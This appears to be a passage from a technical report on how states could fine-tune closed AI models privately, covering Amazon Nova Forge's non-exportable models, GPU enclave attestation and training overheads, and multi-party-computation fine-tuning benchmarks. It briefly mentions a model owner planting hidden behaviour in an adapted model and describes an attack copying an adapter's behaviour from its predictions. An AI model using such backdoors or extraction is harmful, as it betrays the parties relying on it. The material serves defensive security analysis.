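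AWS's current product page, *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, recommends the earliest checkpoint to customers with large amounts of ordinary text, because the model learns a new field most readily at that stage. The middle checkpoint suits smaller collections and uses a lower learning rate. Starting from the earliest checkpoint could help a state with billions of words in its own language, for which a small adapter might not be enough. But the model would not have finished its training in following instructions, so the customer would have to complete that too.

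At every stage of training, including training on instructions, customers can mix their own text with training data that Amazon has selected. This lets them use replay with the model owner's data, which the Hungarian team that made Racka did not have. Amazon says that mixing greatly reduces forgetting compared with training on the customer's data alone, but its launch post contains no measurements to support this. The customers featured on its product page are companies, not language institutes.

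One of them, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, needed a model that could work with its private code. It reports that an adapted Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, by 16 percentage points at writing new code. The claim comes from a testimonial in an advertisement, and newer models might do better without any adaptation. Still, fine-tuning ought to help in a case like this, because no other company's model had trained on that code.

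Nova Forge also lets customers adjust the model's safety and content-moderation settings. Reddit uses it to build a model that moderates posts, and that model presumably has to process a lot of material that an ordinary chatbot would avoid. A security agency might want similar changes.

AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* describes two options: LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and training all the weights. Amazon can offer full training without releasing Nova because the resulting model stays on its servers. A state could therefore train more than a small adapter on a closed model, provided it accepts that it can never download the result.

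LoRA doesn't reduce the hardware requirements in Amazon's tables. For Nova Pro, AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod* lists six servers with Nvidia H100 processors, with or without LoRA. This is consistent with LoRA reducing arithmetic only modestly.

### Can a customer export a Nova model?

When a customer trains a model with multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks that take several steps, Amazon puts the trained model in a Restricted Model Package. According to AWS's *Restricted Model Packages*, the customer cannot download, export or view the model. The customer instead gets a reference number and decides which of its own staff and programs may use the model.

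The customer can test the model by giving that number to Amazon's evaluation service. Starting in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon also planned to accept the number as the starting point for another training job. A customer could then improve a model over many rounds without seeing its weights. An international agreement could use the same method. A beneficiary would hold a reference to its adapter, and the machines that store the weights would use that reference to find the adapter.

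For other kinds of training, where Amazon stores the results suggests how much control customers have over them. HyperPod, Amazon's service for large training jobs, saves checkpoints in storage that Amazon manages and encrypts them with keys that Amazon also manages. Customers cannot use their own keys. The two uses Amazon lists for a checkpoint are evaluating it and running it on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. On the smaller training service, customers may supply their own encryption key, but Amazon still owns the storage. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* introduces a second way to run the models, also on Amazon's cloud.

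Info-Tech Research Group, an analyst firm, also notes that Amazon's documentation describes no way to export the weights. So a customer can train a Nova model extensively but cannot take it elsewhere. Amazon promises on its product page that "Every model you build stays yours", which for a Nova model can only mean that other customers can't use it.

Nova Forge does less to protect the customer's data than to protect the owner's weights. The customer's text stays in its own storage area, but the model's owner also owns that storage and the processors that train on the text. A beneficiary that distrusts the owner would need a technical barrier, such as an enclave, to keep the owner from accessing its data.

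### Closed models on the customer's premises

According to Sawers, Google and Anthropic also still offered fine-tuning in May 2026, Google through its Vertex AI service and Anthropic through Amazon's Bedrock. He doesn't name the models, so it is unclear whether either company let customers fine-tune its best ones.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud systems that can run disconnected from the provider's network. These are standalone systems on the customer's premises or in another secure facility, managed by security-cleared local staff, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Some have no internet connection. Most buyers work in defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

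Google offers its closed Gemini models on one of these systems, Google Distributed Cloud. This comes close to what a beneficiary with secret files would want, because the model runs in the beneficiary's own building and the files never have to leave it. It also puts Gemini's weights on a machine in that building, so Google has to rely on the hardware to keep them hidden.

Meinhardt and colleagues don't report whether customers can fine-tune Gemini on a disconnected machine. An owner would have reason to hesitate to allow this, because it couldn't inspect the training examples, test the adapted model or shut it down from outside, as it can on its own servers. Any checks would have to be part of the software it installs.

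According to the survey, such systems may also not be fully disconnected. Many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch", a supplier's ability to cut off service, because their systems depend heavily on American cloud companies.

### Does adaptation make a state less dependent?

Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as AI sovereignty. They conclude that these offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies. For example, a government may gain control over where its data is stored and who operates the machines but still rely on the same supplier for the model and the chips.

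As of June 2026, public information was available on at least 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives. This count is a poor guide to how many states have an adapted model, because about half of the initiatives involve Stargate data centres, six deal only with education, and one, in Australia, is an investment in other computing capacity. Some partners can use local data to adapt OpenAI's models to national priorities, so governments may still be able to negotiate for adaptation that OpenAI no longer sells to ordinary developers. But they cannot inspect or modify the underlying models themselves.

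Two decisions OpenAI made in 2026 illustrate the finding. Although the customer had done nothing wrong in either case, OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom on its own initiative and closed fine-tuning to new customers on the day it notified developers.

The survey relies on public announcements, so it cannot cover terms that governments negotiated in private. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers is a consultant to Google. The researchers say they worked independently, and their conclusion is not flattering to the funders.

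They recommend that governments consider open-weight models, which a state can adapt without permission. The selection of open-weight models has improved since they wrote. On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) released the weights of Ergo, a model for software work that customers can run on their own hardware and train on their own data. Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, slightly above the 71.3 of Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. On tasks from Amazon's own software work that Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

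The second comparison probably better predicts performance on unfamiliar work, and it suggests that a state still has to accept a considerably less capable model in exchange for control. Neither test measures how well a model writes Icelandic or drafts a legal summary.

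## Can an adapter be trained inside an enclave, and at what cost?

An enclave could let a state have a closed model adapted without showing the state's training text to the model's owner, and the hardware is already on sale. Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia has built a confidential mode into its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and its Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). These GPUs work with an enclave on the server's main processor, the CPU. This enclave is a virtual machine with its own operating system, held in memory that the CPU encrypts.

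### One job from start to finish

Suppose the Norwegian library wants to train an adapter on its licensed newspapers, and a hosting company runs the server. The company's disks hold the base weights, encrypted so that any three of five key holders can unlock them together. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives twelve steps for starting a closed model under similar conditions. The steps end when the model begins to answer questions. A training job can follow most of them, but it must also protect the newspapers and finish cleanly.

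The owner and the library first agree on the training program, because an enclave protects whatever program it runs, including one that leaks the newspapers by writing them to a log or the base weights by hiding them in the adapter file. According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company's design does not protect against malicious software from the model's provider or applications that log what they process. Nvidia thinks the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading all of each other's code. For more sensitive uses, it suggests reviewing the source code, hiring an outside auditor or using reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the code and confirm that the result matches the program that will run. Two states would probably want all of these. The part of the program that trains the adapter can be short, but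 someone also has to check the large software libraries it relies on.

The agreement must also identify the model. The library cannot see the weights, so it might not notice if the owner supplied a weaker version. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the owner publishes a hash of the base weights, a short string computed from them that in practice no other file will match. The training program can recompute the hash inside the enclave and stop if the two don't match.

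Next, the server has to show what it is running. As it starts, the CPU computes hashes of the software it loads and signs a report containing them. The GPUs produce similar reports on their own firmware and settings. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check a GPU's report. The checking software sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The software then verifies the signature against Nvidia's certificates, uses an Nvidia service to check whether any of them have been revoked, and compares the measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values. Intel's certificates serve the same purpose for its CPUs. Everyone therefore has to trust the two chip makers, but doesn't have to rely on the hosting company's claims about what its server is running.

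A report on the virtual machine may not be enough, though. Many data centres manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a session inside a protected virtual machine and read what is there. Schambach and colleagues therefore also measure the running program and send keys only to it. They disable the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory, too. They found no measurable slowdown when running a model with these additions, but published no measurements for training.

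Each key holder then compares the report with the values that the owner and the library agreed on. If they match, the holder encrypts its share of the key with a public key included in the report. The program created that key pair inside the enclave, so only this enclave can decrypt the share. The program can rebuild the full key from any three of the five shares. Nvidia's design has a single authority that releases keys, and it also does not protect against a compromised administrator there. With five key holders, an attacker would have to corrupt three. But the owner has to trust that no three of them will collude, because they could unlock the weights without an enclave.

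The library checks the same report and sends the enclave the key to its newspapers. The library has to trust the program and the chip makers, but it doesn't have to trust the owner or the key holders with its text. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* describes a commercial service based on the same idea, in which sensitive data is visible only to its owners and "a mutually agreed-upon workload".

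Once the program has both keys, it decrypts the newspapers and the weights and copies the weights to the GPUs. Protection slows this copying. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports 3.5 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, a model with 41 billion weights of two bytes each would take about 23 seconds to load over one such link with protection, compared with about two seconds without it.

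The program trains the adapter and tests it on questions the library prepared. It can also run the owner's safety checks. Then it encrypts the adapter for the party that will hold it and sends it out with the test results. The parties have to agree in advance on exactly what may leave the enclave, because even a file of test results could leak secrets.

Finally, the program overwrites its working memory and shuts down the virtual machine, and the CPU discards the memory's encryption key. Nobody outside can observe these steps, so the owner and the library again rely on the program they approved and on the hardware. The encrypted weights stay on the company's disks, and the next job will again need three key holders.

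### Training outside the enclave and checking inside it

Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train a large model inside an enclave, so they propose using one to check the training instead. The provider trains on ordinary machines and records intermediate values at regular points, such as every few layers and every few training steps. It sends the client hashes of these values during training. Afterwards, the client picks random blocks of the computation, and an enclave on the provider's side recomputes them and compares the results. The provider cannot predict which blocks the client will pick, so it risks detection if it cheats.

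This wouldn't help the library, because the provider sees the training text. It could suit a beneficiary whose text is public but who worries that the owner might also train on something else, perhaps to plant hidden behaviour in the adapted model.

The concern about size applies more to CPU enclaves than to recent GPUs. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has nearly 1.5 terabytes. Confidential mode uses only 0.7 gigabytes per GPU.

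### What protection costs on eight Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same training jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The protected runs differed only in using the GPUs' confidential mode and an encrypted virtual machine. The two in-house models they used were a dense model with 41 billion weights, which uses all of them on every token, and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, which uses only some of them on each token.

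Protection increased the time per training step by 13% for the dense model, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and by 11% for the mixture-of-experts model, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds. In FP8, which stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, the dense model's step time rose by 24%, from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds.

Protection slows training at the links between GPUs and barely affects the arithmetic inside them. In the dense model, the training software splits each large matrix among the eight GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the result, and then the GPUs add their parts together in an operation called all-reduce. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass. Each time, the numbers have to leave the chip, and Blackwell GPUs encrypt them first.

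In a separate test on four GPUs, protection cut the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second and raised the time for a very small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to this encrypted communication. But for lower transfer speed alone to add 13% to the dense model's step time, all-reduces would have to take up about 70% of the unprotected step, which seems high.

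Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found other causes. On Blackwell, every exchange between GPUs takes an extra 10 to 15 microseconds, however small the message. Hopper does not encrypt these links but still takes an extra 9 to 13 microseconds, so encryption can't account for most of the delay. They trace it to setup work in Nvidia's firmware. Confidential mode on Blackwell also turns off a feature that lets the switch between the GPUs add up their data, because the switch is outside the protected area. The GPUs then have to do the addition themselves and send more data to one another.

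Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the FP8 result is less convincing. They say FP8 shortens the step, which makes communication a larger share of it. But without protection, the FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, longer than the 13.95 seconds for 16-bit. The 24% figure therefore lacks a good explanation, though this matters little in practice because 16-bit training was faster with and without protection.

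Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but that figure comes from a post about running finished models and is not a good guide to how much an enclave slows training. Asad and Grunseid also measured a loss of 1% to 3% for running models on well-configured software.

### LoRA loses more than full training

Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves. They measured LoRA directly, on eight H200s and eight B300s, with one run in each mode. They report lost throughput, whereas Asad and Grunseid report longer steps, so the table converts both to running time, with unprotected training set to 1.

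| Test | GPUs | Training method | Time with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, 41B dense model | 8 B200 | Full | 1.13 |
| Asad and Grunseid, 43B mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 | Full | 1.11 |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | Full | 1.22 |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | LoRA | 1.48 |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | Full | 1.27 |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | LoRA | 1.42 |

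Protection slows LoRA more because LoRA reduces the arithmetic but leaves most of the coordination. The CPU still has to send the GPUs commands at each stage, and the GPUs still have to exchange results. On a B300, issuing one command takes 26 microseconds with protection and 7.4 without, and a training step may need thousands of commands. LoRA may add more commands, since it places two small multiplications beside each large one.

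Better software could reduce this slowdown. When Asad and Grunseid ran a model on a single GPU with standard software, protection reduced throughput by 35% to 39%. In a test with another model, after changes to the software, the loss was below 1%. They recommend, among other techniques, recording a fixed sequence of commands and replaying it with a single command. Neither team reports applying such changes to LoRA training.

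### About eight minutes for the reference job

Full training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Fully training a model with 41 billion weights on the reference job's 10 million tokens therefore takes about 2.46 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Asad and Grunseid report 627 trillion operations per second without protection and 550 trillion with it. They don't say whether these speeds are for one GPU or all eight, but they give a power draw of 960 watts beside them. A single B200 drew up to 728 watts when they ran models on it, so 960 watts fits one GPU under heavy load and is far too little for eight. If the speeds are per GPU, the job takes 8.2 minutes without protection and 9.3 minutes with it; it would take 65 and 75 minutes if they were for the whole server.

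LoRA cuts the arithmetic by about a third, to four operations per weight per token, so at the same speed the unprotected job would take about 5.4 minutes. The GPUs still exchange their results in both directions, so protection might add the same 1.1 minutes as it does to full training, for a total of 6.6 minutes. If protection instead adds 42%, Verma and Drean's figure for LoRA on the B300s, the total would be 7.7 minutes. Either way, the protected job uses about one GPU-hour.

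Both estimates assume that the job runs as efficiently as the benchmark, whose steps were very large. At 627 trillion operations per second per GPU, each 13.95-second step would cover about 280,000 tokens, so the whole job would take 35 steps. A trainer would probably want smaller, more numerous steps, so the fixed delays would occur more often.

For a dense model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the same method gives about 33 minutes for protected LoRA. The computing would still be cheap, but reviewing the training program would probably cost far more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long the server takes to start and attest.

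A model with 41 billion weights takes up 82 gigabytes, so it would fit on a single B200. Each of the eight GPUs could therefore hold its own frozen copy and train on different articles, provided enough memory was left for the intermediate values. The GPUs would then need to exchange only the adapter's gradients, which are tiny compared with the results they exchange when they share one copy. This might remove much of the overhead of protection, but the published tests do not include this setup, and it would not work for a model too large for one GPU.

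### Why an earlier study found a far larger slowdown

A year before these benchmarks, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much larger slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average across six models, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

Lee and colleagues could not use Nvidia's own protection because Nvidia had not released the drivers needed to run several GPUs together in confidential mode. Instead, they wrote their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs. When they compared these programs with Nvidia's protection on an H100, running times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it did not include the traffic between GPUs, which caused almost all of the slowdown. Blackwell GPUs have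 built-in encryption for the links that carry this traffic.

Their training method also required a lot of encryption. Every GPU held a full copy of the model and trained on different data, and after each step the GPUs combined their gradients for every weight. They passed pieces of the gradients around a ring, encrypting and decrypting at every stop. With n GPUs and k of these all-reduces per step, each GPU performed 4k(n − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 1,704 rounds. Because each GPU processed only one example at a time, it did little training computation between rounds.

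Lee and colleagues cut the slowdown for GPT-2 XL from 41.6 times to about 3 times by combining the gradients into larger bundles, of about 430 megabytes per transfer instead of 44. With a different method, which divides the weights among the GPUs instead of copying them, training on two GPUs took only 21% longer. Verma and Drean later measured a similar increase for full training on real hardware.

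LoRA would avoid much of this traffic even with a copy of the model on every GPU, because its gradients cover only the adapter. The earlier study is a useful warning about frequent small exchanges, but its headline figures are a poor guide to the overhead of training an adapter on current machines.

### Models that need more than one server

Eight B200s can hold about 700 billion weights at two bytes each, with no memory left for anything else. A larger model would have to be split across several servers or stored in a more compact format, and protection between servers is much less developed than protection within one.

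Normally a network card can copy data straight into a GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends. They did not measure the effect on training. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, say this limits H100 machines to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 without protection. Encrypting the network traffic can reduce the speed further.

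How much this matters depends on how the model is split. Suppose a model has eighty layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and runs on two servers. If one server holds the first forty layers and the other holds the rest, training sends 16 kilobytes forward across the network and 16 kilobytes back per token. For 10 million tokens, that is about 330 gigabytes, which takes just under two minutes at 3 gigabytes per second. If every layer is split between the servers, they must combine results four times per layer for each token, twice in each direction. Traffic then grows to about 52 terabytes and takes nearly five hours. Training an adapter for a very large model on several protected servers might therefore be practical if the software splits the model between layers, but nobody has published a test of it.

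Newer hardware may reduce this problem. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A model that needs several Blackwell servers could then train within one protected system. An upcoming standard for connecting devices to enclaves would also let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly again.

### Trust in Intel and Nvidia

All the checks in the job depend on signatures that lead back to Intel or Nvidia. If either company certified a false key, a machine with no protection could pass for an enclave, and the key holders would send it their shares. Using chips from two companies does not help, because the CPU and the GPUs both handle the weights in plaintext, so an attacker would need a false key from only one company.

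Outsiders can check very little of this. Verma and Drean could not find the exact cause of several delays because it lies in Nvidia's closed firmware. If specialists can't determine why an operation is slow, a beneficiary probably can't confirm that the same firmware has no backdoor.

Intel and Nvidia are both American companies. An American model owner may readily accept that, but a beneficiary that wants to hide military documents from the United States would have to consider whether the US government could compel either company to help expose them. Nvidia could also stop adaptation jobs by revoking the certificates of the GPUs that run them.

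### Who houses the machine?

Nvidia markets its system as a way for providers of closed models to deploy them on machines that the customer controls. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights on customers' premises. The beneficiary's documents would never have to leave the building, as with Gemini on Google's disconnected system.

The arrangement would also give the beneficiary physical access to a machine that holds the base weights. Researchers have shown that people with such access can defeat some enclave protections, and the makers reply that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Nvidia says its design does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which reveal secrets through signals such as timing or power use.

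A company that pays for a model would risk its contract by attacking the chips, and it probably has no laboratory for doing so. A state may have such a laboratory, and it can take as long as it likes with a machine in its own building. Hopper GPUs leave the links between them unencrypted, so a Hopper server would be a poor choice. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links, but sources disagree about whether their memory is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues say it is, as do Asad and Grunseid, while Verma and Drean say that data there is unencrypted. Before sending its weights abroad, an owner would want Nvidia to clarify this. Some designs reduce the risk by combining enclaves with disguised weights.

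If the owner houses the machine, the beneficiary's text is at risk instead, because the owner has physical access to it. The Norwegian library might accept this if its licences allow it, but a security agency would not. Whoever houses the machine can also refuse to run a job, because enclaves protect secrets but do not guarantee service.

The obvious compromise would be a site in a third country, with guards from both sides and sealed equipment. If the parties can't agree on one, the need to prevent release of the weights is a reason to put the machine on the owner's premises. A successful attack there would expose the texts of the jobs run on that machine, whereas one on a beneficiary's premises would permanently release the whole model.

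## Can an adapter be trained under secure computation?

Two kinds of cryptography could remove the need to trust Intel and Nvidia with decrypted weights. In multi-party computation (MPC), several servers train the adapter on numbers split among them. In homomorphic encryption (HE), a server calculates on encrypted numbers. Both are far slower than an enclave. Most published methods hide the training text but not the base weights.

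### Multiplying numbers that nobody can read

Suppose two key holders each run a server, and during training a base weight of 7 must be multiplied by an input of 12 from the Norwegian library's newspapers. As before, the numbers are remainders after division by 100. The owner splits the weight into random shares of 58 and 49, which sum to 107, leaving a remainder of 7. The library splits its input into 33 and 79, which sum to 112, leaving 12.

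If each server multiplied its own shares and they added the results, they would get 58 × 33 + 49 × 79 = 5,785, which leaves 85 instead of 84, because this omits the products of one server's shares with the other's. To include those products safely, the servers need random numbers from a third party, the dealer. The dealer picks a = 23 and b = 41, computes their product (943, which leaves 43), and splits 23, 41 and 43 into shares for the servers.

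| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| Input | 33 | 79 | 12 |
| a | 70 | 53 | 23 |
| b | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| a × b | 88 | 55 | 43 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, and its share of b from its share of the input. The servers exchange the results, so both learn that the weight minus a is 84 and the input minus b is 71. These values reveal nothing about the weight or the input because a and b are random. The product of the weight and the input is (a + 84)(b + 71), or ab + 84b + 71a + 84 × 71. Each server uses its own shares to compute its part of the first three terms, and server 1 adds the last. Server 1 ends up with 82 and server 2 with 2, which sum to 84, or 7 × 12.

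Cryptographers call the dealer's three numbers a Beaver triple, and *SecP-Tuning* uses these triples for its multiplications. Real systems typically use remainders after division by 2⁶⁴ and apply the method to whole matrices. Each share of a weight then takes eight bytes, compared with the usual two for the weight itself. For a model with 175 billion weights, each server would need 1.4 terabytes to hold its shares.

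LoRA helps a little here. Since W never changes, the servers could exchange the masked W once and reuse it for the whole job, with a fresh b for each input. For each token, they would then exchange only the masked input, which has d numbers, instead of a d-by-d matrix.

Neither server can learn the weights from its own shares, but the two can recover them by pooling shares. The dealer knows the mask on W and each server knows the masked W, so the dealer and either server could also recover the weights together. To reduce the number of outsiders, the owner could run one server and the beneficiary the other. The owner would keep its shares of the weights private, and the beneficiary its shares of the text. They would still need a dealer that neither could persuade to collude.

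### Why training takes so many messages

Multiplying two shared numbers takes one exchange of messages. The servers have to build every other operation from additions, multiplications and comparisons, and comparisons require much more communication. To compare two shared numbers, the servers convert their difference into shared bits and extract the sign. According to *SecP-Tuning*, this takes seven exchanges for 64-bit numbers.

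Softmax needs a lot of these. It is the step in attention that turns a list of scores into proportions that sum to one, by subtracting the largest score, taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. For 512 scores, the standard protocols need about 109 exchanges:

- 72 to find the largest score, in nine rounds of pairwise comparison
- 8 for the exponentials, which the servers approximate by repeated squaring
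- 28 to compute one divided by the total, by successive approximation
- 1 for the final multiplication

The servers can process all the scores in a layer at once, so the number of exchanges doesn't grow with the amount of text. But the exchanges have to happen one after another. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to arrive, as it might between two countries, softmax alone adds more than four seconds of delay per layer, regardless of bandwidth.

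Running a model requires only a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass through the same layers and then an optimizer step, which uses the gradients to update the adapter. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Division and square roots are slow in MPC.

*SecP-Tuning* reports timings for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 with 24 layers and about 355 million weights, on texts of 512 tokens. The forward pass took 216 seconds, the backward pass 555 and the optimizer 21. Training on a text therefore took 3.7 times as long as running the model on it.

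LoRA would save most of the optimizer's time because it updates far fewer values, but the optimizer took under 3% of the total. LoRA would also avoid computing gradients for W, but the softmaxes and the other slow functions would all remain. Training fewer values can do little to reduce the total time. Prompt tuning, a related method, trains only a set of vectors placed in front of the text, in this case 50. This cut the optimizer's time to under four seconds, but the whole iteration took 882 seconds, longer than full fine-tuning, because the 50 extra positions had to pass through every layer. LoRA adds no positions, so it should be faster than prompt tuning.

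### Ten minutes and 970 gigabytes

According to *SecP-Tuning*, each iteration of full fine-tuning takes about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of communication on a 3-gigabit-per-second link. These figures can't all be right, since 970 gigabytes would take 43 minutes to send at that speed.

The results for slower links have the same problem. At 100 megabits per second, sending 970 gigabytes would take 21.6 hours, but the reported time is 92 minutes. Even if the unit was meant to be gigabits, sending the data would take 2.7 hours. The communication figure is therefore unreliable, at least as a measure of the data sent in those tests.

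The reported time looks like a simpler mistake. The table gives a total of 651.598 seconds, but the three stages add up to 791.598. The paper's figure of 73% for the backward pass and optimizer matches the larger total, so an iteration probably took about 13 minutes.

The paper also doesn't make clear how much text an iteration covers. It lists a batch size of 16 texts among its settings but doesn't give the batch size for this test. If one iteration covers a single text of 512 tokens, the 10-million-token reference job needs 19,531 iterations. That would take 136 days at 10 minutes per iteration, or 179 days at 792 seconds, and about 19 petabytes of communication based on the reported figure. If an iteration covers 16 texts, the job takes 11 days at 792 seconds per iteration and 1.2 petabytes. Even 11 days is far longer than the roughly seven minutes in which eight protected GPUs could train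 an adapter for a 41-billion-weight model, and the model in this test has less than 1% as many weights.

### Training without a backward pass

*SecP-Tuning* replaces the backward pass with trial and error. The data owner puts 50 trainable vectors in front of its text, splits the result into shares and sends them to the two servers, which also hold shares of the model. The servers run the forward pass and return shares of the prediction. The data owner combines these and measures the error in plaintext on its own computer. It then adjusts the vectors using an optimizer called CMA-ES, which tries 20 candidate sets at a time and moves towards those with the lowest error.

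The method also replaces softmax with an approximation based on cosines, which need little communication in MPC. The dealer gives the two servers shares of a random angle t and of its sine and cosine. To compute cos(x), the servers reveal only δ = x + t, in which the random t hides x. Each server then calculates the sine and cosine of δ in the ordinary way and combines them with its shares of sin(t) and cos(t) to get a share of cos(x) = cos(δ)cos(t) + sin(δ)sin(t). The whole calculation takes one exchange.

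Together these changes cut the time per iteration to 55 seconds. According to the paper, this is 12 times faster than full fine-tuning, with 17 times less communication, and 16 times faster than ordinary prompt tuning, with 20 times less communication.

These ratios overstate the benefit, because an iteration here appears to be one forward pass with one candidate. The data owner needs 20 such passes for each update, which takes about 18 minutes, longer than an update in full fine-tuning. The paper's figures for complete training runs are a better guide. On SST-2, a task of labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, training took 8.8 hours, about 7 times faster than full fine-tuning (65.9 hours) and about 10 times faster than prompt tuning (86.2 hours).

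With 16 training examples per label, the method scored 88.1% on SST-2, compared with 85.4% for full fine-tuning. But it was five to seven points worse than full fine-tuning at classifying news articles and Yelp reviews, and it scored 53% on a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 50%.

For the Norwegian library, the main limitation is that the method can teach a model very little. The search adjusts only 500 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into the 50 vectors. By the earlier estimate of two bits per trainable number, those 500 numbers could store about 1,000 bits, while the newspapers contain about 10 million. A thousand bits may be enough to tell a model which kind of answer to give, but it is not enough to teach it Nynorsk.

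The data owner also needs the base model's table of token vectors, which holds a row of numbers for each token, to convert its text into vectors before sharing them. If no part of the model may be released, the servers would have to do this conversion too, which would add to their computation.

### Putting the backward pass back

In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter with the backward pass and the optimizer entirely in MPC. Their method lets a company train its adapter on a customer's data without seeing the data or showing the customer the adapter, but the base model is public. The customer can therefore run the first 16 layers of RoBERTa-large on its own computer in plaintext, and only the last eight, which have adapters, run in MPC.

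Training on SST-2 took 2.5 hours. Over four tasks, the adapter was 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average than *SecP-Tuning*, and its accuracy was within two points of that from the same training in plaintext.

In Xie and colleagues' work, the backward pass needed only about a seventh as much communication as the forward pass, so it need not be as demanding as *SecP-Tuning* found. They save values from the forward pass so that the backward pass consists only of multiplications. Their base weights are also public, which helps because a server can multiply its share by a known number without sending any messages. Most of the remaining overhead came from softmax and from GELU, a function that each layer applies to thousands of numbers per token.

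On Yelp reviews averaging 100 tokens, one step with 32 reviews took 283 seconds and required 137 gigabytes of communication. At that rate, the reference job would take about 10 days and 430 terabytes of communication. If the base weights were secret, the library could not run the first 16 layers itself, so the servers would have to run all 24 layers instead of only the last 8. Tripling the forward pass raises the estimate to about 27 days and 1.2 petabytes, excluding the extra messages needed to multiply by a secret W.

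Even this figure is too low for the library's purpose, because these tasks need only one label per review, so the servers compute a single small softmax over the possible labels. To learn from newspapers, a model has to predict every next token, which requires a softmax over the whole vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 entries, at each position in the text.

A larger model would also cause more rounding failures. The servers store fractions as whole numbers and have to drop the surplus digits after every multiplication. Communication is lowest when each server rounds its own share, but occasionally the two roundings don't match and the result is wildly wrong. Xie and colleagues detect the affected training steps by their enormous gradients and discard them without revealing which ones. They discarded about 10% of the steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp. If eight layers spoil half the steps and every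 layer is equally likely to fail, eighty layers would spoil all but about one in a thousand. A large model would need a more careful rounding method, which requires more communication.

Xie and colleagues also showed that *SecP-Tuning* and similar methods can let the data owner copy an adapter's behavior without receiving the adapter. They kept the adapter on the servers and let the data owner see only the predictions from a single training step. By adding 512 public sentences to that step, the data owner could train a copy that agreed with the original adapter on about 94% of SST-2 test sentences. This would matter if an agreement kept adapters on the model owner's side and gave beneficiaries only a reference to them, as Amazon does with some Nova models, but not if the beneficiary is meant to have the adapter.

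### Why some published costs look so low

*PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports figures thousands of times lower. One batch of 16 texts took 1.4 seconds and 180 megabytes for BERT-large, a model about the size of RoBERTa-large. Less precise rounding cut this to 0.7 seconds and 45 megabytes.

Their method, function secret sharing, splits functions as well as numbers. The dealer gives each server a key that represents half of the function. The servers reveal the input plus a random number, and each applies its key to that sum to get a share of the answer. Squaring a number this way takes half as much communication as ordinary multiplication. Overall, You and colleagues measured a 2.2-fold speed-up, a quarter of the communication and no loss of accuracy compared with ABY2, an older secret-sharing system.

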